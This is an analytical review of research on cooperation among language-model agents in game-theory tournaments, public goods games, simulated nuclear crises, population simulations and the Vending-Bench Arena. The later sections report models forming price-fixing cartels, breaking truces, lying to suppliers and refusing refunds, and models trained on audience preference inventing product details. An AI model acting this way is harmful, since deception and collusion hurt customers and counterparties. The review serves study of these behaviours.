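Reciprocity is worthwhile only if the match is likely to continue. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take this into account. They ran seven tournaments with small models from OpenAI and Google, and added a model from Anthropic in the last one. The models made 31,949 decisions in total. Most of their opponents were classical strategies such as tit for tat. The researchers told the models how likely the match was to end after each round and instructed them to maximise their total score. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated at three continuation probabilities.

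| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88% | 87% | 96% |

At w = 0.25, which is too low for tit for tat to resist invasion, a player facing tit for tat can expect 5.3 points from always defecting and 4 from always cooperating. Gemini adapted by defecting. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before, and Gemini's copies and other defectors soon drove it out of the population. In one of its written explanations, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end but cooperated anyway to build trust in case it went on, which was a mistake given the goal in its instructions.

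When matches were expected to be long (w = 0.9), greater capability made Gemini more cooperative. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only 63% of the time. It kept provoking defections from the win-stay lose-shift strategy and averaged 29 points per match against it, while the newer model averaged 38.

The last tournament, at w = 0.9, contained three language models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy and another that played at random. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of rounds. In the round after a partner exploited them, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. At this w, a player can profit by defecting against a reciprocator that forgives more than about a quarter of defections, so Claude and GPT-4o mini were exploitable. GPT-4o mini's position worsened during this tournament, but Claude's improved.

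Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these differences as strategic fingerprints characteristic of each company. The evidence is thin, since they ran each tournament once, with one or two small models per company. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-5, also from OpenAI, did cooperate less as w fell from 0.99 to 0.5, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama didn't change. Llama never forgave a defection in these runs, and that strategy can sustain cooperation down to w = 0.5 without any adjustment. Claude's strategy was poorly suited to short matches, because at w = 0.5 a constant defector would score 7.3 points against it, compared with 6 for a cooperator.

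Pal and colleagues also paired the models in games of ten rounds. When the researchers told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, in the last round of every game. It earned 32 points to its partner's 27 in each game against another model. The other four could have gained the same way, and they kept cooperating only because they failed to act on the deadline. An agent that thinks further ahead might be harder to cooperate with.

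### Recalled game theory

The iterated prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating what it has read. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't explain their results, because no text lists the right move against a random program or another language model. They also point out that most of the models' written explanations mentioned the opponent's likely behaviour or the chance that the match would end. But textbooks discuss both, so a model could defect at w = 0.25 by applying the lesson that cooperation needs a long future.

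Researchers often rename the moves to disguise the game, but models may still recognize it if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs as well, and the models mostly cooperated less as cooperation required a larger sacrifice. They also asked the models for strategies that base each move on the last two rounds, about which much less has been written. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate fully with copies of themselves and give no opponent a reason to deviate. The strategies from Gemini and Llama did not meet both conditions. At least some models can therefore go beyond the best-known examples, but a tournament in the standard game is still weak evidence of how a model will behave in an unfamiliar game.

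### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, cooperated less than models without reasoning in several experiments, even though reasoning could help them see the advantage of mutual cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared the two kinds of model in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which each model played 100 times.

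| | Cooperated without reasoning | Cooperated with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected without explicit reasoning, and Claude almost always cooperated even when it reasoned explicitly, so explicit reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. Results from a one-shot game can't show that reasoning makes a model worse at pursuing its own interests, because defection serves those interests better when the game is played only once.

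Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a one-shot public goods game in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it used fifteen steps. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and one of its lists ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest, so part of the fall may come from a goal that the steps introduced.

In repeated play, defection lowered the reasoning models' own earnings too. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then cooperated less, and each additional o1 lowered the group's earnings. However, Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated, so o1 may sensibly have played each round as if it were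 the last.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models more information about past rounds. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could see what everyone had contributed. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was shared equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other.

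Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in a similar experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. In its written explanations, o1-mini appealed to maximising its own payoff, but it earned less than Llama, 39.8 tokens per round compared with 46.8. The prompts named no goal, so in this case the selfish aim came from the model.

The paper's subtitle, which says that reasoning models become free-riders, is too general. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At medium effort it never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, the level that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count as free-riding. The high setting was run only once and its contributions varied widely, but these figures give no sign that more reasoning by the same model reduces cooperation. The other comparisons are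 between models that differ in much besides reasoning.

### Instructions to maximise points

One sentence in the prompt can affect play more than switching models does. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time. When they asked for fair outcomes instead, all five models became highly cooperative.

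Switching to defection is a poor way to maximise points over several rounds, even though it looks like obedience. Against a partner that stops cooperating after one defection, a constant defector soon earns 1 point per round instead of 3. GPT-5 and Llama responded to the same sentence with strategies that still reward a cooperative partner. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments were also told to maximise their score, and most of them cooperated in over three quarters of rounds when w was 0.75 or more. Those models had to explain each move before making it, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. The two studies also used different models and otherwise different wording, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain.

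An instruction can also introduce envy by accident. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) told agents to aim for "the highest personal score" in a tournament, which an agent can reach by lowering everyone else's score. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated in only 22% and 21% of rounds. When Tonini and Galke divided the agents into two rival teams and told them to aim for the highest team score as well, the rates rose to 32% and 43%, mainly because agents cooperated more with their own side. The experiment changed the goal and the rivalry together, so it can't show that rivalry alone raised cooperation.

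### Responding to risk and to partners

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that cooperates is responding to its situation or would do the same thing in every situation. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, there is a probability p that everyone loses what they have left. If each player contributes 20, they all keep the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so meeting the target is worthwhile only if p is above 1/2, and every contribution is wasted if p is zero.

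Huynh and colleagues tested five recent models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. Most contributed about 20 units whatever the risk, and four of the five contributed about 20 units or more even when there was no risk. The researchers then told the models, in a sentence added to the instructions, that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player when all six players were copies of the same model. The last row gives the contributions that earn the group the most.

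| | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

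Stating the goal stopped Claude and Gemini from paying to prevent a loss that couldn't happen, but it didn't make them weigh the size of the risk. A very cautious player might reasonably contribute at 10% risk, but the models' answers to separate questions suggest that their play didn't reflect what they could work out about the risk. In those questions, which didn't state the goal, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified which choice had the higher average payoff, and changed their answer as the risk changed. In the game, they contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk.

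The models responded more to their partners than to risk. When partners were scripted to always give the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, and risk explained very little. Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once the pool was full or could no longer be filled. Qwen and Grok kept contributing, but they may have miscounted, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

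A model's weaknesses can stay hidden when it plays only with copies of itself, as happened with the self-play agents in Hanabi. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the other five had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall.

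### Matching human averages

People responded to risk far more than these models did. In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. In other games, a model's average cooperation can come close to that of people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Cooperation among copies of Llama 4 fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the Llama agents 29%.

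Some of that agreement comes from selection, because the researchers tested nine models and kept the one closest to the human results. Individual behaviour didn't match. People varied more than twice as much as the agents in how often they cooperated, which is unsurprising because every agent was the same model. The agents also followed different rules. After defecting, people on the grid were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just cooperated, while the agents were less likely to. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with random players, some of the averages and fluctuations fitted better, but the agents' rules still didn't match people's. A simulation like this could correctly predict the overall level of cooperation but be wrong about how people would react to a new incentive.

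### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied threats and attacks, which none of these games allow, by putting Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To add noise, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with another, always a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

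Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7% of all actions.

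Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In open-ended crises it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Animals with no later chance to breed also fight without restraint, and a leader certain to lose on a fixed date has similarly little to protect. But the crises with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

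The results are a warning about how these models can behave in such a role, but they don't establish the rate of escalation to expect in a real crisis. The sample is small, and no people played the same scenarios for comparison. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which may have discouraged concessions.

Payne sees striking parallels between the models' play here and the distinctive strategies of each company's models in the earlier tournaments, but the parallels are loose. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in those tournaments, while Claude Sonnet 4 was the quickest of the three to use nuclear weapons here. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when a match was likely to end immediately, but GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive as the end approached. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from testing the exact model, with the exact instructions it will have, than from how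 its developer's earlier models played.

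## What selection among deployed agents favours

When users copy setups that have worked for others, the mix of agents changes. A strategy that does well at first may then fail, as the Harrington strategy did in Axelrod's simulation. Testing agents one at a time therefore can't show how a population will end up behaving.

### Copying among pairs

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated such a population in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. ChatGPT-4o then turned each written strategy into code. Each simulated player had one attitude and played each 1,000-round match using a randomly drawn strategy with that attitude.

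Twelve players then went through a Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 as a model of how genes spread in a finite population:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player. A player's fitness is its total payoff.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever that player has earned.
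4. These steps repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over the population with a probability equal to its initial share. If four of twelve players started out aggressive, aggression would take over in a third of the runs, so a lower proportion means that selection works against it.

Selection at each step is weak. With ChatGPT-4o's strategies and four players of each attitude, an aggressive player would average 2.08 points per round, based on the published payoffs, and the others about 2.47. The next player copied is therefore aggressive 30% of the time, compared with 33% if all players scored equally. This small disadvantage adds up over many replacements, and aggressive players took over in only 14% of runs.

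With eight aggressive players at the start, all three attitudes average 1.94 points, so selection favours none of them. Aggression won 66% of these runs, almost exactly its initial share. Cooperative and neutral players earn about 3 points per round from each other but only 1.55 from aggressive players. Aggressive players earn 1.81 from each other. Like reciprocators among defectors, cooperative and neutral players have to meet each other often enough to make up for their losses against aggressive players.

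Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended it in August to models from four Chinese companies. All three studies asked for strategies in three ways: with a direct request, with a direct request followed by a round of self-criticism and rewriting, and through a story such as a trade negotiation. The table gives the lowest and highest share of runs that aggression won across these models and prompts. Noise reversed 10% of moves.

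| | Equal numbers | Equal numbers, noise | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected without selection** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| **Four newer Western models** | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| **Four Chinese models** | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |

With equal numbers and no noise, aggression won less often than expected by chance in all 30 combinations of model and prompt. The two later papers emphasise how often the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others, which happened in 10 of 12 combinations for the Western models and 6 of 12 for the Chinese ones. Aggression's share of wins is a better measure, because cooperative and neutral strategies nearly always cooperate with each other and it matters little which of them wins. When Zúñiga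 Bolívar had a different model translate about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the number of combinations in which the cooperative attitude led rose from 6 to 9, while aggression's share of wins changed by no more than 4 percentage points.

Noise at this level is severe, since at least one player's move goes wrong in 19% of rounds. Willis and colleagues suggest that it helps aggressive players by making exploitation look like a mistake. In their results, noise also directly cut what Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned from each other, from 2.99 points per round to 2.07. In a balanced population, that reduces the cooperative strategies' lead over aggressive players from 65% to 24%.

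When most players were aggressive and moves were noisy, aggression won an average of 57%, 65% and 68% of runs in the three studies, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Noise therefore mostly removed the selection against aggression. Only some models' aggressive strategies gained a real advantage from noise. Qwen3-Max's, for example, won up to 44% of noisy runs that began with equal numbers.

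Self-criticism made aggressive strategies more successful, which Willis and colleagues consider a potential danger. With an aggressive majority and no noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies originally won 12% of runs, and 59% after rewriting. But the rewritten strategies were also much less aggressive. They earned 2.43 points per round from each other, compared with 1 for the originals, so a population they took over would be far better off than one taken over by the originals.

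The August study also found that companies in the same country can differ more than countries do. With equal numbers, no noise and the direct prompt, aggressive strategies won 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the average was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models. One model translated all the Chinese models' strategies into code, so differences in coding ability can't explain the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek.

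### Copying in larger groups

Players in a Moran process of this kind meet one partner at a time. The 2026 simulation by Willis and colleagues put assistants into groups instead. Its 512 users copied each other's setups and chose among Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, each model had written 512 strategies in advance under a selfish instruction and another 512 under a collective one.

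The users' assistants played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** Contributions double in value, and all players share the result equally.
- **Collective risk:** Everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Those who don't contribute also keep 1 unit of their own.
- **Common pool:** Each player takes either a single or a double share of a stock. If everyone takes a single share, half the stock is left and grows back completely. If everyone takes a double share, nothing is left to grow back.

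Players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who. Each generation of the simulation then had four steps:

1. Users play four games each, in random groups of 4 or, in separate runs, of 64.
2. Each user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and decides whether to copy the peer's setup.
3. The model and the instruction in each setup each have a 0.25% chance of being redrawn at random.
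4. A user whose setup has changed draws a new strategy from the ones written for that setup.

The probability of copying in the second step is

1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where π is the user's own payoff and π′ the peer's, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The number β sets how strongly users respond to a difference, and it was 1 in the main runs. Unlike the Moran process, this one never settles on a single type, because random changes keep bringing the others back. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs per game and group size.

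| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for collective risk is as complete a failure as the 4% for public goods. The lowest possible total in this game occurs when a group falls one contributor short and wastes all its contributions, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%.

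Selfish instructions didn't always produce bad outcomes. In the common pool game with groups of four, 41% of users ended up choosing Gemini with a selfish instruction, and the resulting strategies preserved the stock fairly well. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, this combination spread to 87% of users and welfare rose to 94%, even though only 12% of users still gave a collective instruction. But in groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about 50% welfare even when every player had a collective instruction.

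Copying can also spread a model that is worse for the group. In the public goods game, groups of only selfish Gemini strategies maintained good welfare, while groups of only selfish GPT strategies had close to the minimum welfare. Yet in groups of 64, selfish GPT made up more than 65% of the population, compared with 16% for selfish Gemini. A user gains by switching to a less cooperative assistant when the other 63 members of the group bear almost all of the loss.

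### Why large groups fare worse

In the public goods game, a contribution returns half its value to the contributor in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, a contribution helps only if the group would otherwise have fallen one contribution short. If every other player contributes half the time, this happens 37.5% of the time in a group of four and about 10% of the time in a group of 64. The common pool dwindles towards zero if more than a third of the players always take double shares and the rest take single ones.

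Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some groups of four consist only of collective users, and their high payoffs attract imitators. If 40% of users are collective, about one in 39 groups of four will be entirely collective, while a group of 64 practically never will be.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Playing more games per generation evens out such luck, but when users played 16 games instead of 4, welfare in the public goods game fell only from 65% to 63%. If strategies ignored what others did, a member of a group of four would always earn half a unit more per round by keeping its contribution, so selfish strategies would still earn more on average. Conditional cooperation therefore seems to matter more. In a group of four, each player accounts for a third of the behaviour that each other member observes, so one defection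 can be enough to change how the others play.

One of GPT's typical collective strategies, for example, contributes as long as at least half the group did in the previous round. In a group of 64, it keeps contributing even if 32 members free-ride, and a single member's choice rarely changes whether it contributes. When it does stop, it also hurts the members who were still cooperating, which is why reciprocity weakens in large groups.

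The collapse in groups of 64 therefore doesn't contradict the success of cooperation in the Moran studies, because an aggressive player in a pair faces retaliation aimed at it alone across 1,000 rounds. The apparent conflict in Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper is with an earlier version of the group study, which reported that newer models made outcomes worse. The revised version tests different models and doesn't repeat that claim. The May paper leaves open whether the copying rule or population size explains the difference, but population size is an unlikely cause, since the groups of four also came from a population of 512.

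The comparison between groups of 4 and 64 is strong evidence about group size, because everything else stayed the same. Groups of 64 did much worse than groups of 4 at every value of β that Willis and colleagues tried. The role of anonymity is less certain, because no version let players identify who had defected. The group games were also much shorter than the pairwise matches, and players knew when the games would end. Almost all the selfish strategies defected in the last round.

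These results all come from simulated users. Real language models wrote the strategies, but they were fixed before play began, and nobody measured how real users choose assistants. Brand loyalty or the trouble of switching could slow the spread of selfish setups. Real users could also talk to each other and agree on limits, which the simulation didn't allow.

### Training to win an audience

In a market, customers do much of the selecting. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches that win customers, campaign statements that win votes, or social media posts that win attention. The products, candidates and news stories were real.

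For each product, the model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and each chose one. The model then trained on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. Training for elections and social media worked the same way.

The table gives the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how many messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

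| | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the model said the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. In another, the model's post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

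El and Zou's headline figures make the trade look more dramatic than this. Their largest increase in disinformation, 188.6%, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the election figures in their summary come from different models. For Qwen's sales pitches, the increase in the table amounts to about four messages in 1,024. The reported standard deviations come from judging the messages repeatedly, not from repeating the training, so they don't measure how much results might vary between training runs.

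El and Zou also used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story. Training improved win rates by about as much as with the first audience, or more. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, relative to their starting levels. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. There is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of training increases exaggeration and populism than that it increases outright falsehood in general.

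In the one case that El and Zou tested with people, participants also preferred the trained model, choosing the trained Llama's sales pitches over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This supports the claim that persuasiveness carries over from simulated customers to real ones, but it is not evidence that the false details made the pitches persuasive.

The simulated customers compared messages without seeing the facts behind them, so they could reward a detail without knowing it was invented. Accuracy also fell in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market when errors went unpunished. Real customers can return a product that isn't made of silicone, and El and Zou expect that knowledgeable users might reduce the problem. The problem doesn't require rival companies, since each model here competed only with its own alternative drafts. Any developer that trains on what an audience prefers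 could get the same effect.

OpenAI blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election content, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates running a business in Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location, which can lead to price wars.

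Competition between agents can also lead to cartels. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one in the Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test that put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a busy San Francisco street, where they could email each other under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

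That cent shows how strong the temptation to defect can be. If three sellers divide the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents for every bottle the three sell in total. If every customer goes to the cheapest machine, a seller who drops to $2.14 earns 64 cents for each of those bottles until the others respond. As with pricing algorithms, cooperation among the sellers would have harmed their customers, who benefited from Sol's dishonesty as long as prices stayed down.

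Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up products.

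Other Arena results are mixed on whether the market rewards dishonesty. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Its source is a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has an interest in the comparison. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. It still joined cartels, though less than earlier models had. These models also differ in how well they plan and negotiate, so their rankings can't show how much any of them gained or lost by lying.

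Better behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

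Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than when a model ran its business alone. This suggests that rivals increase misconduct, although an agent without rivals also has fewer ways to misbehave, since it cannot join a cartel or break a truce. The models also knew they were in a simulation, and might behave differently with real customers.

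Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes deployed agents that decided what to stock and how much to charge at seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines were in different companies' offices, so they don't test the Arena's rivalry in the real world.

The Arena doesn't copy winners or replace losers. Selection would begin if businesses chose agents by their results. A shop owner who compared only final balances would pick Opus 5 from the three models on the San Francisco street, without seeing the broken truces or the unpaid refunds.

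## Which conditions for cooperation AI agents share with organisms

Natural selection favours defectors unless something directs the benefits of cooperation mainly to cooperators. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, described five ways this can happen. For each, he derived the condition under which natural selection can lead to cooperation, using the donation game, where a cooperator gives up an amount c so that another individual gains b.

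| | Condition | Symbols | If b is three times c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinship** | rb > c | r: chance that two individuals share a gene by descent | r above 1/3 |
| **Direct reciprocity** | w > c/b | w: chance of another round with the same partner | w above 1/3 |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | q > c/b | q: chance of knowing another individual's reputation | q above 1/3 |
| **Networks** | b/c > k | k: average number of neighbours | fewer than 3 neighbours |
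| **Group selection** | b/c > 1 + n/m | n: maximum group size; m: number of groups | n less than twice m |

### Reciprocity, networks and groups

The rule for direct reciprocity is the same as Axelrod's threshold for tit for tat, because both of his fractions equal c/b in the donation game. Meeting this condition protects only reciprocators that are already common. At w = 0.5, common reciprocators can resist defectors if b is more than twice c. But b must be more than four times c for a single reciprocator to be more likely to take over a population of defectors than it would be by luck alone.

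Cooperation through reciprocity requires that the same individuals meet repeatedly, so that help can be returned. Reindeer mothers that nurse each other's calves may be an example, according to *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*. Among AI agents, two companies' purchasing agents that negotiate every week could easily meet this condition, but an assistant that books a single table at a restaurant its user will never visit again does not.

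Indirect reciprocity can work between strangers. People give to charities that will never repay them, and others who hear of it may treat them better. Nowak thinks only humans use indirect reciprocity in its full complexity, because spreading gossip requires language. Software can share complete records, so q, the probability of knowing another's reputation, could be very high among AI agents.

An agent with a bad record may be able to open a new account, and a cooperator in Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity helps anyone it doesn't know to be a defector. In that model, the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, and cooperation can resist defectors only if the probability q of knowing another's reputation exceeds c/b. If b is twice c, q must exceed 1/2. Suppose agents can look up 80% of the names they meet, but half the defectors have changed theirs. Cooperators then recognise only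 40% of defectors, so defectors do better than cooperators.

On a network, cooperators can survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help each other. Tumours may contain such clusters, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* discusses how all five of Nowak's routes might apply to cancer. The rule b/c > k also depends on how strategies spread. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it in 2006 for populations in which neighbours compete to fill the place of an individual that dies. If an individual instead reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, such clustering gives cooperators no advantage.

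An agent on the internet can deal with thousands of others, which makes k very large. Users can also copy a setup from anyone, as they did in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, and this scatters cooperators that might otherwise form clusters. Networks are therefore more likely to support cooperation among agents that deal with a few fixed partners and whose users learn mainly from those partners.

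In Nowak's model of group selection, individuals reproduce within their own group, and a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two and displace another group. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors. Darwin had suggested something similar about human tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for each other. For selection to favor cooperation when there are ten groups of up to ten members, the benefit to the recipient (b) must be more than twice what the cooperator gives up (c). With ten groups of up to 100, b must be more than 11 times c.

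Rival companies that each run a team of agents are roughly equivalent to competing groups of organisms. With five companies and 100 agents each, b would have to be more than 21 times c for selection to favour cooperation. But a company doesn't have to let its own agents compete with each other to be copied. If it copies or replaces whole teams, an agent gains nothing by exploiting its teammates, and selection favours cooperation within the team whenever b exceeds c.

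### Copies of the same model

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers have a relatedness (r) of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so either rescue would on average save one copy of a gene for each copy he lost. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which leave no offspring but help the queen, a relative, pass on genes they share with her.

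Two copies of a language model have identical weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If this counted as complete relatedness (r = 1), copies should help each other whenever the benefit to the recipient, b, exceeds the cost to the helper, c. But relatedness matters in biology because a relative that survives produces more carriers of the shared genes, whereas a model gets more copies when developers and users choose it. If an assistant gives up the last table at a restaurant so that a copy can book it for someone else, its own user may well switch to another assistant. A developer that judged the model by the satisfaction of all its users would reward the same act. Copies therefore share an interest only if the people who select them judge them by their combined results.

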